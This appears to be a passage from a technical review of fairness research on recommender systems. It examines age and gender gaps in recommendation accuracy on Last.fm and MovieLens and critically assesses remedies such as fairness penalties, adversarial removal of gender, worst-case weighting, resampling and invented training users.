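People who give up on a service early may not appear in an audit. Researchers often remove users with few interactions because a model can learn little about them. Rampisela and colleagues kept only users with at least 50 interactions in their Last.fm data. If poor recommendations drive away more women than men, the women who remain will tend to be the ones the system serves well, and the audit will underestimate the gap.

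### Children and older listeners

Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *The Impact of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children*, examined the youngest Last.fm listeners in LFM-2b. They trained the models on listening from June to August 2013, tuned them on September and tested them on October. Splitting by date is stricter than hiding random items, because the model can't train on data from after the period it has to predict.

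The table shows each age group's share of all listening in the wider dataset, followed by NDCG for lists of 50 songs. The scores are low partly because the models had to choose from about 160,000 songs.

| Age | Share of listening | Matrix factorisation | Graph-based model | Popularity list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–16 | 7.1% | 0.0269 | 0.0146 | 0.0061 |
| 17–29 | 73.1% | 0.0185 | 0.0129 | 0.0055 |
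| 30–65 | 14.7% | 0.0174 | 0.0104 | 0.0052 |

With matrix factorisation, children's scores are 45 per cent higher than those of the young adults who dominate the data. Listeners aged 30 and over, who are also a minority, have the lowest scores. All three differences between the age groups are statistically significant, so a group's small size alone does not predict poor recommendations.

Ungruh and colleagues attribute the children's advantage to popularity. The youngest listeners in particular tend to have more popular songs among their hidden items, and the genres of popular songs suit children's tastes better than those of the other groups. Young adults have more varied tastes.

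The researchers also retrained the models using only the 1,215 children, who make up less than 7 per cent of the users. Removing the adults should have helped if their tastes had been crowding out the children's. The score for matrix factorisation hardly changed, from 0.0269 to 0.0270, though the recommended genres matched the children's histories slightly better. The graph-based model's score fell sharply, from 0.0146 to 0.0026.

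The popularity list's score improved from 0.0061 to 0.0112 when it used only children's listening. Children's favourites therefore differ from everyone else's, and matrix factorisation had apparently learned much of this difference from the mixed data.

This experiment tests the effect of population imbalance more directly than a comparison of age groups does, because the same children appear in both versions. But removing the adults also left the model with far less data, which should lower accuracy, and fewer songs to choose from, which should raise it. These effects could hide a benefit or harm from training on children alone.

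### Comparisons with other models

Even when matrix factorisation shows a gap between groups, another method may be no fairer. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023), in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, present a case study in which a film service considers replacing a nearest-neighbour model with matrix factorisation. They tested both models on MovieLens with 1,500 users and five hidden films per user. Their main measure was rank-biased precision, in which each place on the list counts 80 per cent as much as the place above it.

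| | Mean | Median | Score at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.061 | 0.021 | 0.173 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.057 | 0.012 | 0.163 |
| Popularity list | 0.035 | 0.000 | 0.134 |

The difference in means between the first two models was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). But the nearest-neighbour model gave women noticeably worse recommendations than men, and matrix factorisation closed that gap. Most of the overall improvement came from better recommendations for women, and men's recommendations did not get worse on average. However, about 30 per cent of users got worse recommendations.

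When the researchers repeated the experiment 50 times with different random splits and starting values, the overall improvement varied from run to run, but the narrower gender gap persisted. They used default settings and present the case as an illustration of their approach to evaluation. They also warn against searching through many groups and measures for a favourable result. Neophytou and colleagues found that matrix factorisation was less accurate for women, so the narrower gap may depend on the version of the model and how it was tuned.

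Matrix factorisation also did better than a nearest-neighbour model in Kowald's results. On Last.fm and MyAnimeList, its error for the low-interest group was smaller than the nearest-neighbour model's error for any group.

There is less evidence on neural networks and language models. Rampisela and colleagues tested four small language models released in 2024. They also ran a nearest-neighbour model and NeuMF, a neural variant of matrix factorisation, but omitted their figures, so readers can't tell which approach is fairer.

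Their results for language models show how easily chance can look like a demographic difference. On MovieLens, the most accurate model's NDCG had a standard deviation of 0.055 across 12 groups. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.33, so the average for a group of median size, 31 people, has a standard error of about 0.06. Chance alone could therefore produce most or all of the spread. The F-statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation within them, should be around 1 when the groups don't really differ. On MovieLens it was 0.47. On Last.fm, with 16,611 users in 29 groups defined by gender, age and region, the F-statistic was 2.19, which is stronger evidence of real differences. The worst-served quarter of those groups had an average NDCG of 0.240, compared with 0.462 over all users.

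Researchers can audit language models in another way, by requesting recommendations with and without a statement of the user's identity and comparing the lists. *FairEval* (2025) tested ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash this way. For ChatGPT's film recommendations, the similarity between the list with no stated identity and the lists for different racial groups varied by 0.14 across groups. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B the same 25 items from a person's history, with or without one sentence stating the person's gender, age or both.

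Standard matrix factorisation has no input for identity, so its list would stay the same and it would pass any such test perfectly, however badly it served a minority. A list that does change isn't necessarily worse. When Rampisela and colleagues included personal attributes in their requests, accuracy generally changed little, but on Last.fm the NDCG of one model, Ministral-8B, fell from 0.310 to 0.208, a loss that only a comparison with people's actual choices could reveal.

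Language models can also favour some groups without information about identity. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had three models choose from 10,000 social media posts by 1,000 people who had reported their own demographics. The study measures whose posts the models recommend, not how well the recommendations serve readers. When given only the text of the posts, the models over-represented authors aged 65 and above by 3.5 percentage points. They favoured posts about news and social issues, which made up 48.7 per cent of this age group's posts but only 15.3 per cent of posts by authors aged 18 to 24.

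Adjusting for topic, length, sentiment and other features of the text reduced the typical demographic association by about a third. As with usage, this helps explain how the difference arises, but older authors still get more attention.

*Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025) instead asked people to rate descriptions of their own musical taste, which language models had written from their listening. Women rated the descriptions 0.07 to 0.16 standard deviations lower than men did, depending on the language model. Older people gave higher ratings, the reverse of the age pattern Neophytou and colleagues found, and having mainstream tastes made no clear difference. But one of the paper's correlations implies a sample of only about 80, and a good description of someone's taste doesn't guarantee good recommendations.

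### What hidden items and group labels leave out

Observation bias affects the hidden items as well as the training data, which can distort a comparison between groups. Suppose a woman and a man would both enjoy the same 20 films, all missing from the training data. He has watched 8 of them and she has watched 4, because the service rarely showed them to her. The audit uses the films each person has watched as their hidden items. A perfect recommender suggests ten of the 20 films to each person at random. On average, four of his recommendations match hidden films but only two of hers do. The recommender appears half as good for her, although she would enjoy every film it recommended.

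An audit can also underestimate the model's error for a group. In the programming course example, it would do so for women, because the women whose ratings the model predicted worst were the least likely to appear in the test data.

Group labels are coarse too. MovieLens has seven age bands, and the oldest covers everyone aged 56 and over. Melchiorre and colleagues compare only women and men because their data has no finer categories, and they acknowledge that two categories don't represent everybody. Combining labels gives more detail but soon produces tiny groups. When Rampisela and colleagues divided the people in a job application dataset by degree, experience and field of study, the median group had seven people and the smallest had one. No public label identifies the minorities within each gender in Yao and Huang's example, such as women who enjoy STEM.

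Few public datasets include demographic labels. MovieLens releases after the 1M version leave them out, so an audit published in 2026 may still rely on film ratings from 2000. LFM-2b has not been publicly available since April 2024, which makes it hard for other researchers to check the results for children. Common preparation steps narrow the data further. Ungruh and colleagues removed songs with fewer than ten interactions, and note that rarely played songs may reflect distinctive tastes.

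All of these recommender audits use stored data or run models outside the service that would deploy them. The papers do cite evidence from live services, but it concerns other kinds of system. Ekstrand and Pera draw on a 2017 study in which Mehrotra and colleagues examined how satisfied different demographic groups were with a search engine. Melchiorre and colleagues describe two studies in which Facebook and Google showed advertisements for well-paid jobs more often to men than to women. On Facebook, this happened because advertisements aimed at young women were more expensive and the system tried to spend as little as possible. None of these studies tests whether a recommender predicts one group's tastes less accurately than another's.

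A service could test this by randomly assigning users to two models and comparing the results for each group, the next step Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz envisage in their case study. If women given the better model then used the service more, that would also be evidence that poor recommendations had been reducing their usage.

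## Trials of remedies that change the training objective

The standard training objective has no term for group membership. One family of remedies changes the objective so that a model scores worse in training if it serves groups unequally. Propensity weighting and the penalty on the strongest pattern change the objective too, but most methods in this section also need group labels.

Nearly all the evidence comes from the researchers who designed each method. Their trials can show that a method lowers the measure it targets, on their data and against their baseline. The trials are weaker evidence that people get better recommendations, because the designers also choose the measure and may tune their own method more carefully than the baseline.

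### From a measure to a penalty

Yao and Huang turn each of their five measures into a penalty and add it to the usual objective:

average squared error + regularisation + unfairness

For value unfairness, each training step first predicts every recorded rating with the current vectors and offsets. For each course, it then computes w and m, the average errors for the women and men who rated it, and adds up a penalty on the differences between w and m. Finally, it adjusts all the vectors and offsets slightly to lower the sum of the prediction error and the penalty. Yao and Huang give accuracy and fairness equal weight.

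The absolute value |w − m| has a sharp corner at zero, which makes training less efficient. Yao and Huang therefore replace it with (w − m)² when it is below 1. Training requires every student's gender, but not the four student types or the course topics.

The penalty counts each group's average equally, however few ratings it is based on. Suppose courses have 100 ratings on average, and only 5 of the 100 ratings for one course come from women. A gap of half a point between w and m then pushes each of those five predictions 20 times as hard as an error of half a point on a single rating would. This gives a small group much more influence, but it also magnifies the effect of chance. If the five women happen to give unusually high ratings, the model has to fit them. Yao and Huang warn that when ratings are very sparse, fairness on the training data does not always carry over to new predictions.

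In principle, the penalty should roughly double the training time. In a test with 400 students and 300 courses, training took 13.46 seconds without a penalty and 43.71 seconds with a penalty on value unfairness. The researchers attribute the extra time to overhead in their code.

### Large gains on simulated courses

Yao and Huang tested the penalties on three random datasets from their course simulation, with both population imbalance and observation bias. Each row below is a separate model.

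| Penalty | Squared error | Value | Absolute | Under | Over | Non-parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.649 | 0.443 | 0.107 | 0.544 | 0.362 |
| Value | 0.130 | 0.245 | 0.177 | 0.063 | 0.199 | 0.324 |
| Absolute | 0.205 | 0.535 | 0.267 | 0.135 | 0.400 | 0.294 |
| Underestimation | 0.269 | 0.512 | 0.401 | 0.060 | 0.456 | 0.357 |
| Overestimation | 0.130 | 0.296 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.228 | 0.321 |
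| Non-parity | 0.324 | 0.697 | 0.453 | 0.124 | 0.573 | 0.251 |

The value penalty cut value unfairness by 62 per cent and squared error by 59 per cent. The drop in error is surprising, because an extra requirement normally makes a model somewhat less accurate.

One likely reason is that the penalty uses gender labels, which the standard model does not. In this simulation, gender determines how likely a student is to enjoy any course that appeals mainly to women or to men. If there are 100 courses of each type, predicting each gender's average recorded rating for each course would give a squared error of about 0.10 on the same test pairs. This is lower than the error of every model in the table, even though the prediction ignores individual tastes.

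The penalty may also have helped a poorly trained model learn faster. The baseline did little better than predicting 0 for everything, so much of the improvement may reflect the baseline's weakness. A stronger comparison would give the standard model each student's gender, using the extension that Koren and colleagues describe, and train it until its error stopped falling.

A model can also avoid the penalty without helping a minority within a gender. On the training ratings, the rule based on gender averages would make w and m both 0 for every course, so it would incur no penalty. But for women who enjoy STEM, it would predict a rating of about −0.2 on STEM courses, when their expected rating is +0.6. Yao and Huang don't report errors for each of the four types of student, so their results don't show whether these women benefited.

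Some penalties made other measures worse. Penalising absolute unfairness raised underestimation unfairness from 0.107 to 0.135. Penalising non-parity raised value, underestimation and overestimation unfairness. With the printed settings, perfect predictions would have a non-parity of about 0.29 on the test pairs, because women's and men's true average ratings differ. The non-parity penalty lowered non-parity to 0.251, below the value for perfect predictions.

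### Small gains on film ratings

For a test on real data, Yao and Huang selected MovieLens films from five genres in which women and men differ in how often they rate films, how highly, or both. They kept people who had rated at least 50 of these films, which left 2,953 users and 1,006 films.

| | Romance | Action | Science fiction | Musical | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings per woman | 54.79 | 52.00 | 31.19 | 15.04 | 17.45 |
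| Ratings per man | 36.97 | 82.97 | 50.46 | 10.83 | 23.90 |
| Women's average rating | 3.64 | 3.45 | 3.42 | 3.79 | 3.65 |
| Men's average rating | 3.55 | 3.45 | 3.44 | 3.58 | 3.68 |

Men and women differed much more in which films they rated than in the ratings they gave. Men rated about 60 per cent more action films than women did, but both gave them an average of 3.45. The largest difference in average rating was 0.21 points, for musicals.

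Over five random splits of the data, the value penalty reduced value unfairness only from 0.234 to 0.223, and squared error from 0.887 to 0.886. Each of the other penalties also improved the measure it targeted, with almost no change in error. The underestimation penalty reduced underestimation unfairness from 0.107 to 0.102, but raised non-parity from 0.036 to 0.058.

The smoothing may partly explain why the effects were so small. A gap of 0.65, the average in the simulation, adds 0.42 to the penalty, but a gap of 0.23 adds only 0.05, which is small compared with a squared error of 0.887. A larger weight on fairness might have had more effect.

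There may also have been little real unfairness to remove. In *A Fairness-aware Hybrid Recommender System*, Farnadi, Kouki and colleagues (2018) ran Yao and Huang's models on a similar selection of 443,079 ratings of 1,305 films. The value penalty reduced value unfairness from 0.395 to 0.390 and increased RMSE from 0.944 to 0.948. Each round tested the models on a fifth of the ratings, or about 68 per film. If 17 of those came from women and 51 from men, even an unbiased model with this RMSE would have a value unfairness of about 0.21 that no penalty could remove. The figure would be higher for films with fewer ratings.

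### Equal averages and equal exposure

The simplest independence penalty from Kamishima and colleagues increases with the difference between two groups' average predictions. Yao and Huang based their non-parity penalty on it. On MovieLens, Yao and Huang's penalty cut non-parity from 0.036 to 0.010 and left the error at 0.887.

A model can satisfy this penalty without changing anyone's recommendations. Raising every woman's offset by 0.026 points would close that much of the gap, but it would leave the order of each woman's predictions unchanged because it adds the same amount to all of them. The later versions by Kamishima and colleagues are harder to satisfy this way because they also compare the spread of predictions.

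Cho and colleagues' equal-experience method penalises DEE, the measure of unequal exposure, so it needs labels for items as well as users. However, it can include unrated user-item pairs.

DEE is hard to use in training because it depends on a count of yes predictions. A small change in a prediction usually leaves the count the same, so it gives no direction for improvement. Cho and colleagues replace the sudden switch from no to yes with a smooth curve. A prediction exactly at the threshold counts as half a yes, and one slightly above it counts as a little more. They multiply the squared errors by 1 − λ and DEE by λ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1.

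They compared this method with a value-unfairness penalty and two independence penalties. One independence penalty equalises the share of yes predictions between women and men, and the other equalises it between two kinds of film, such as action and war films versus musicals and romances. The last two columns show the gaps in these shares on MovieLens.

| Penalty | RMSE | DEE | Value unfairness | Gap between genders | Gap between kinds of film |
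|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.854 | 0.245 | 0.323 | 0.006 | 0.129 |
| DEE | 0.864 | 0.001 | 0.294 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Value unfairness | 0.853 | 0.366 | 0.094 | 0.026 | 0.139 |
| Independence from gender | 0.855 | 0.249 | 0.329 | 0.000 | 0.136 |
| Independence from kind of film | 0.855 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.007 | 0.000 |

The DEE penalty nearly eliminated unequal exposure and increased RMSE by about 1 per cent. The penalty for independence from gender had almost nothing to correct because women and men already received nearly equal shares of yes predictions overall. The value penalty made exposure less equal, as Cho and colleagues had argued it could.

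On Last.fm, the DEE penalty cut DEE from 0.084 to 0.008, but raised RMSE from 0.672 to 0.689 and value unfairness from 0.230 to 0.278. Enforcing independence from gender on the same dataset had the side effect of widening the gap between kinds of music from 0.020 to 0.322. A service therefore has to decide whether it wants accurate predictions or equal exposure before choosing a penalty.

The same paper has the clearest evidence that a penalty can remove a gap in average errors without making individual predictions much better. In the simulation with the strongest observation bias, the value penalty reduced value unfairness from 0.465 to 0.0003, but RMSE fell only from 0.889 to 0.884. Large errors remained, but they cancelled out when averaged within each gender. The printed formula for value unfairness uses the recorded ratings, so part of the near-perfect score may also come from fitting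 ratings used in training.

### Removing gender from user vectors

A model can learn a person's gender from their ratings even though nobody supplies it. Adversarial training is meant to remove this information by training two models against each other. One model predicts gender from the user vectors, and the other, the recommender, adjusts those vectors to make the gender prediction fail while still predicting preferences well.

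*Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (Resheff, Elazar and colleagues, 2018) applies adversarial training directly to user vectors. A second model learns to predict a user's gender from their vector. Each training step adjusts the vector to improve recommendations and to make the gender prediction worse, with a constant λ setting the weight of the second goal. The second model keeps learning from the changed vectors.

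On MovieLens, where 71.7 per cent of users are men, a classifier correctly identified the gender of 77.0 per cent of users from ordinary vectors of ten numbers. With λ = 1, its accuracy fell to 71.7 per cent, no better than guessing that everyone is a man. Other types of classifier did no better. But with vectors of 50 numbers, the same λ raised accuracy from 77.8 to 86.0 per cent, while a λ of 0.1 lowered it to 72.2 per cent. Resheff and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to remove the information.

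In *Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2021) pass the user and item vectors of a trained recommender through a neural network that filters out gender. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict gender from the filtered user vectors. Filtering these vectors alone may not be enough, because the films someone has rated also reveal gender, so the adversary also receives an average of those films' vectors.

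They measured how much gender information remained by training a classifier on 80 per cent of users and testing it on the rest. They used AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random member of one gender higher than a random member of the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Data | Model | RMSE | AUC for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | Matrix factorisation | 0.868 | 0.662 |
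| MovieLens | With parity penalty | 0.862 | 0.843 |
| MovieLens | With adversarial filter | 0.915 | 0.504 |
| Last.fm | Matrix factorisation | 0.711 | 0.551 |
| Last.fm | With parity penalty | 0.735 | 0.665 |
| Last.fm | With adversarial filter | 0.710 | 0.543 |

The filter removed nearly all the detectable gender information on MovieLens but raised RMSE by 5 per cent. Last.fm had less gender information to remove, and the error hardly changed. The parity penalty made gender much easier to detect on both datasets. This supports the suspicion that penalties based on group labels cause the vectors to encode those labels, and it may help explain the large gain in accuracy in Yao and Huang's simulation.

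Wu and colleagues don't compare accuracy for women and men, so their results can't show whether the filter helped the group with worse recommendations. It could make those recommendations even worse. In Yao and Huang's simulation with an even population, a vector with no information about gender can't predict preferences for courses that appeal mainly to women or to men. The best prediction for those courses is 0, which is 0.6 too low for one gender and 0.6 too high for the other. Even if predictions for STEM courses were perfect, value unfairness would be 0.8, worse than the standard model's 0.649 with both biases.

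Removing gender therefore makes most sense when the aim is privacy or independence. *RAID* (2025), a method designed for privacy, adds a separate training objective for each attribute it hides and needs labels for that attribute.

Earlier adversarial methods also require retraining whenever a service wants a different balance between fairness and accuracy. *Post-Training Fairness Control* (Chen, Chen and Zhao, 2026) introduces Cofair, a system that avoids this. All users' vectors pass through one shared layer and through five small networks, one for each level of fairness. Training penalises any user's vector that reveals more about gender at a stricter level than at the level before. After training, the service can switch between levels.

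In the paper's test of Cofair's components, moving from the loosest to the strictest level reduced the difference between the items recommended to women and men by 30 per cent, from 0.271 to 0.189, and lowered NDCG by 5 per cent, from 0.2015 to 0.1913. The paper reports that training Cofair on MovieLens took about 36 seconds, while the method of Wu and colleagues took about 18 minutes to produce five levels.

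Cofair comes with a proof that the difference between two groups' average predictions can't exceed the adversary's best score. As printed, this limit is trivial, because that score is always at least 1 and the difference is never more than 1. But the proof also gives a useful limit, the score minus 1.

### Fairness rules in a hybrid recommender

Farnadi and colleagues add fairness to a different kind of model, a hybrid recommender that combines average ratings with the ratings of similar users and similar films. A fuller version also uses demographic information and film genres. The model expresses each relationship as a rule that can be partly true, and converts ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

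For example, one rule is that if two users are similar and the first likes a film, the second does too. If the first user's rating is 0.8 and the prediction for the second is 0.5, the prediction falls short by 0.3, which adds to the total penalty. A prediction of 0.8 or more adds nothing. The system chooses the predictions that minimise the total penalty, in which some rules count more than others.

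The fairness rules add two numbers for each film, one tied to women's ratings and the other to men's, and penalise any difference between them. Similar rules apply to each genre. The rules are therefore closer to a parity penalty for each film and genre than to a penalty on unequal errors.

| Model | RMSE | Non-parity | Value unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and film averages | 0.997 | 0.144 | 0.385 |
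| Matrix factorisation | 0.944 | 0.084 | 0.395 |
| Matrix factorisation with value penalty | 0.948 | 0.131 | 0.390 |
| Hybrid without demographics or genres | 0.922 | 0.224 | 0.354 |
| The same hybrid with fairness rules | 0.908 | 0.159 | 0.358 |

The hybrid's richer model gave it lower value unfairness than matrix factorisation. Adding the fairness rules slightly increased value unfairness, from 0.354 to 0.358, but reduced non-parity, as expected from their design, and made the predictions more accurate. Pulling the two genders' ratings of a film together may have steadied estimates based on few ratings, as regularisation does.

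The comparison with matrix factorisation is also uneven. Farnadi and colleagues ran Yao and Huang's models with default settings for 100 rounds of training. Matrix factorisation had higher value unfairness than a model that used only averages, which fits the earlier estimate that much of this score is noise.

### Training for the worst-served users

A model can also close a gap by serving both groups badly, so some methods instead minimise the loss of the worst-served group. *Towards a Fairer Non-negative Matrix Factorization* applies this to a model whose vectors contain no negative numbers. Like the PCA penalty of Xu and colleagues, it measures each labelled group's loss against a model trained on that group alone. It then divides by the size of the group's ratings table, so that large groups don't dominate, and minimises the largest of these losses.

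This may still leave the worst-served group with useless recommendations. In the 100-person table, the only rank-one compromise that ranked items correctly used negative predictions, which a model restricted to non-negative numbers can't produce. Xu and colleagues also describe a version of their method that caps each group's loss and minimises the overall error within that limit.

Large recommenders can instead use distributionally robust optimisation, which gives more weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest loss. Wen, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally-robust Recommendations for Improving Worst-case User Experience*, report that a streaming version improved both worst-case and overall performance on two large datasets. But Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues (2024), in *Improving minimax group fairness in sequential recommendation*, point out that such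 methods depend on group labels and have trouble with people who belong to several groups. One alternative they tested needs no labels and minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss among the worst cases.

*Safe Collaborative Filtering* (Togashi, Oka and colleagues, 2023) applies CVaR to matrix factorisation. The method computes each user's loss and finds a threshold that separates roughly the worst-served 30 per cent from the rest. It then gives each user a weight that rises gradually with their loss, from almost zero far below the threshold to nearly full far above it. The gradual change keeps training stable. The method updates all the vectors with these weights and repeats the process.

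The table compares its recall with that of a well-tuned standard factorisation, measured over the top 20 recommendations for MovieLens 1M and the top 50 for the other two datasets.

| Data | Standard, all users | CVaR, all users | Standard, worst 30% | CVaR, worst 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 0.345 | 0.352 | 0.117 | 0.128 |
| MovieLens 20M | 0.526 | 0.531 | 0.209 | 0.215 |
| Million Song Dataset | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.096 | 0.098 |

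Recall for the worst-served users rose by 10 per cent on the smallest dataset but by only 2 to 3 per cent on the larger ones, with almost no loss for the average user. Each pass through the training data took 7 to 9 per cent longer. A version without the gradual change in weight did worse than standard factorisation on every dataset, even for the worst-served users.

This trial is stronger than most of the others because the baseline is competitive, and Togashi and colleagues repeated the MovieLens 1M comparison on 50 random splits of the data. The test users were also new to the model, which computed their vectors in the ordinary way from 80 per cent of their interactions, so any benefit had to come from better item vectors.

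But the worst-served 30 per cent may leave out most of a particular minority, and may differ from model to model. They can also include people with erratic histories whom no model would serve well. Giving those people more weight could make the model fit noise.

The size of the worst-served share matters even when it includes the whole minority. In the 100-person table, a rank-one model that keeps the majority's pattern has a squared error of 10 for each of the ten minority users and 0 for everyone else. If training minimises the average error of the worst-served 30 people, 20 of them are majority users. Moving towards the minority's tastes would raise those 20 users' errors by more in total than it lowered the minority's, so training would still keep the majority's pattern. A compromise gives a lower average only if the worst-served share is below 20 per cent, so that minority users make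 up more than half of it.

A developer without group labels wouldn't know how large a share to choose. MovieLens 1M records gender and age, so researchers could check which groups the worst-served users belong to and whether those groups benefit. But Togashi and colleagues report only overall recall and recall broken down by how well the model serves each user.

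## Trials of remedies that change the data or the output, and independent re-tests

A penalty has to fit the training objective of a particular model. Other remedies instead change the training ratings or the model's predictions and recommendation lists. They work with almost any recommender, so a service can add one without rebuilding its model, and other researchers can test the same remedy on many models and datasets.

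### Equal numbers from each group

Resampling addresses population imbalance by leaving out users from the larger group, or repeating users from the smaller one, until both groups have equal weight in training. Ekstrand and colleagues tried this alongside their audit of films and music.

The two versions have different effects. In the 100-person table, with two dimensions, no offsets and λ = 5, the predictions would be:

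| Training data | Majority's predictions for popular items | Minority's predictions for niche items |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 and all 10 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Ten from each group | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All 90, and each of the 10 repeated nine times | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Both versions close the gap, but leaving people out does so by making predictions for the majority as weak as those for the minority. Repetition works well here because the ten minority users agree perfectly and their ratings contain no noise. With real ratings, repeating a person nine times also repeats the chance errors in their ratings.

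Changing the training data seems to bring little benefit on real datasets. Resampling barely narrowed the gender gap that Melchiorre and colleagues found on Last.fm, and training matrix factorisation only on children's data hardly changed its accuracy for children.

Resampling also requires a label for the group that has too little data. Yao and Huang's simulated students include as many women as men, so balancing the genders would not help the small group of women who enjoy STEM.

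### Invented users

In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2018) add invented users instead of repeating real ones. Each invented user has a rating for every item, and the model trains on both real and invented ratings. The results include only the predictions for real users.

Invented users affect real people through the item vectors. If each vector had a single number and the user numbers stayed fixed, training would set an item's number to

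(sum of rating × user number) / (sum of user number² + λ)

where both sums run over everyone who rated the item, including the invented users. Changing an invented rating shifts the item's number, and with it everybody's prediction for that item.

The method starts with arbitrary invented ratings and trains the model. It then calculates how a small change in each invented rating would affect a chosen unfairness score, adjusts the ratings to lower the score, and repeats. The ratings have to stay on the scale, which was 0 to 5 in the tests, and most ended up at one end or the other.

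Extreme ratings give an invented user a lot of influence. Suppose one invented user joins the 100-person table and rates every niche item 5 and every popular item 0. With two dimensions and λ = 5, the predicted ratings of niche items for minority users rise from 0.5 to 0.73. But if the model has only one dimension, four such users make the minority's pattern stronger than the majority's, and the model no longer captures the tastes of the 90 real people in the majority.

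Rastegarpanah and colleagues tested the method on the 1,000 most active users and 1,000 most rated films in MovieLens 1M. They measured individual unfairness as the variance of users' mean squared errors, and group unfairness as the variance of groups' mean squared errors. The groups in this test were film genres, not groups of people. The table gives results on held-out ratings.

| How the invented ratings were chosen | Individual unfairness, 20 invented users | Group unfairness, 5 invented users |
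|---|---|---|
| No invented users | 0.1087 | 0.0088 |
| Full method, random starting ratings | 0.1157 | 0.0035 |
| Full method, identical starting ratings | 0.0985 | 0.0042 |
| Shortcut | 0.0800 | 0.0055 |

The shortcut computes one invented user's ratings in a single step, sets each to 0 or 5, and copies that user as often as needed. It did best on individual unfairness. The full method with random starting ratings lowered individual unfairness on the training data but raised it slightly on the held-out ratings, which suggests overfitting.

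In the best group result, adding five invented users cut the variance between genres by 60 per cent. Predictions improved for every genre, and most for documentaries and horror films, which had started with the largest errors. Better regularisation might have achieved some of this improvement, because the squares of the invented users' numbers add to the denominator in the formula above just as λ does, and so also shrink the item vectors. The researchers chose λ by validation, but a comparison with slightly larger values of λ would show how much the invented opinions themselves contributed.

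The data were also unusually dense, with ratings for about 36 per cent of user-film pairs, compared with 4.5 per cent in the whole of MovieLens 1M. They included no people who rate few films, and the study didn't compare demographic groups, so it doesn't show whether invented users would help a minority.

In another experiment, Rastegarpanah and colleagues added invented users to reduce how much predictions for the same film varied between people. Adding ten invented users to 1,000 real ones changed the top recommendation for 84 per cent of people, while RMSE on the known ratings rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. The technique comes from research on attacks that poison a recommender with fake ratings, and an outsider could use it to help or harm a group.

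### Invented interactions for underserved people

Baidya, Patra and Dash (2026), in *A Counterfactual Approach for Addressing Individual User Unfairness in Collaborative Recommender System*, keep the real users and add invented interactions to some of their histories. The method needs no group labels. It first looks for candidates, people who have few interactions or whose own training items the model ranks badly. A second model then suggests items that each candidate might like. The number of additions is

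10 × √(average user's interactions / this user's interactions)

so someone with a quarter of the average history gets 20 invented interactions and an average user gets 10.

The method adds these interactions for one candidate at a time and retrains the main model. It keeps the candidate if accuracy improved for that person or for users as a whole. Finally, it adds the main model's top suggestions to the history of every candidate it kept and trains once more.

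Baidya and colleagues used the graph-based model LightGCN, so their results apply only indirectly to plain matrix factorisation. The table shows NDCG for the top ten recommendations.

| Data | Users | LightGCN | With invented interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | All | 0.1843 | 0.1993 |
| MovieLens 100K | Selected | 0.1629 | 0.2163 |
| Amazon Beauty | All | 0.0262 | 0.0645 |
| Amazon Beauty | Selected | 0.0084 | 0.0240 |
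| MovieLens 1M | All | 0.1324 | 0.1325 |
| MovieLens 1M | Selected | 0.0835 | 0.0879 |

On MovieLens 100K, the screening step kept 27 of 372 candidates. When the researchers skipped it and added interactions for all 372, the candidates' NDCG fell from 0.1600 to 0.1395, and everyone else's fell too. Inventing data for people with short histories can therefore make their recommendations worse.

The gains on MovieLens 100K are hard to interpret. Changing the histories of 27 users, 3 per cent of the total, raised NDCG for the other 916 by 7.5 per cent, which is a surprisingly large effect. Differences between training runs may explain some of the gain, but the paper gives only one score per model, with no spread across repeated runs. On MovieLens 1M, which has over six times as many users, the overall gain disappeared.

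Baidya and colleagues also report that their method far outperformed earlier ones, but most of the difference comes from the underlying model, so the comparison is weak evidence of which remedy works best. On MovieLens 100K, LightGCN without any remedy had an NDCG of 0.1843, compared with 0.0960 for the equal-exposure penalty of Cho and colleagues and 0.0269 for the invented users of Rastegarpanah and colleagues.

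The method retrains the model once per candidate, which would take a great deal of computation for a service with millions of users. It also draws the invented interactions from models' predictions, so the additions may only reinforce what a person's record already shows.

Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Graph Augmentation for Consumer Unfairness Mitigation in Recommender Systems*, describe a related method that adds links between users and items to reduce unfairness between groups of users. They report a better balance of fairness and accuracy than earlier remedies on two public datasets. Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, change the rating values instead, but they measure only how evenly items appear in recommendations and leave fairness to users for later work.

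### Correcting a group's average error

Ashokan and Haas (2021) correct the model's predictions without changing the training data. They calculate the model's average error for each group on the training data, then add it to that group's new predictions.

In the earlier programming course example, 100 of 500 women would rate the course 5 and the other 400 would rate it 2. If the model predicts 2 for all of them, its predictions are 0.6 too low on average, so the correction adds 0.6 to every woman's prediction.

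| | True rating | Before | After | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women who love programming | 5 | 2 | 2.6 | −3.0 | −2.4 |
| 400 women who don't | 2 | 2 | 2.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| All 500, average | 2.6 | 2 | 2.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

The average error is now 0, but the model is wrong about all 500 women, whereas before the correction it was right about 400 of them. Its predictions for the women who love programming are still 2.4 points too low. The women's RMSE falls only from 1.34 to 1.2, the lowest value possible when the same number is added to every woman's prediction.

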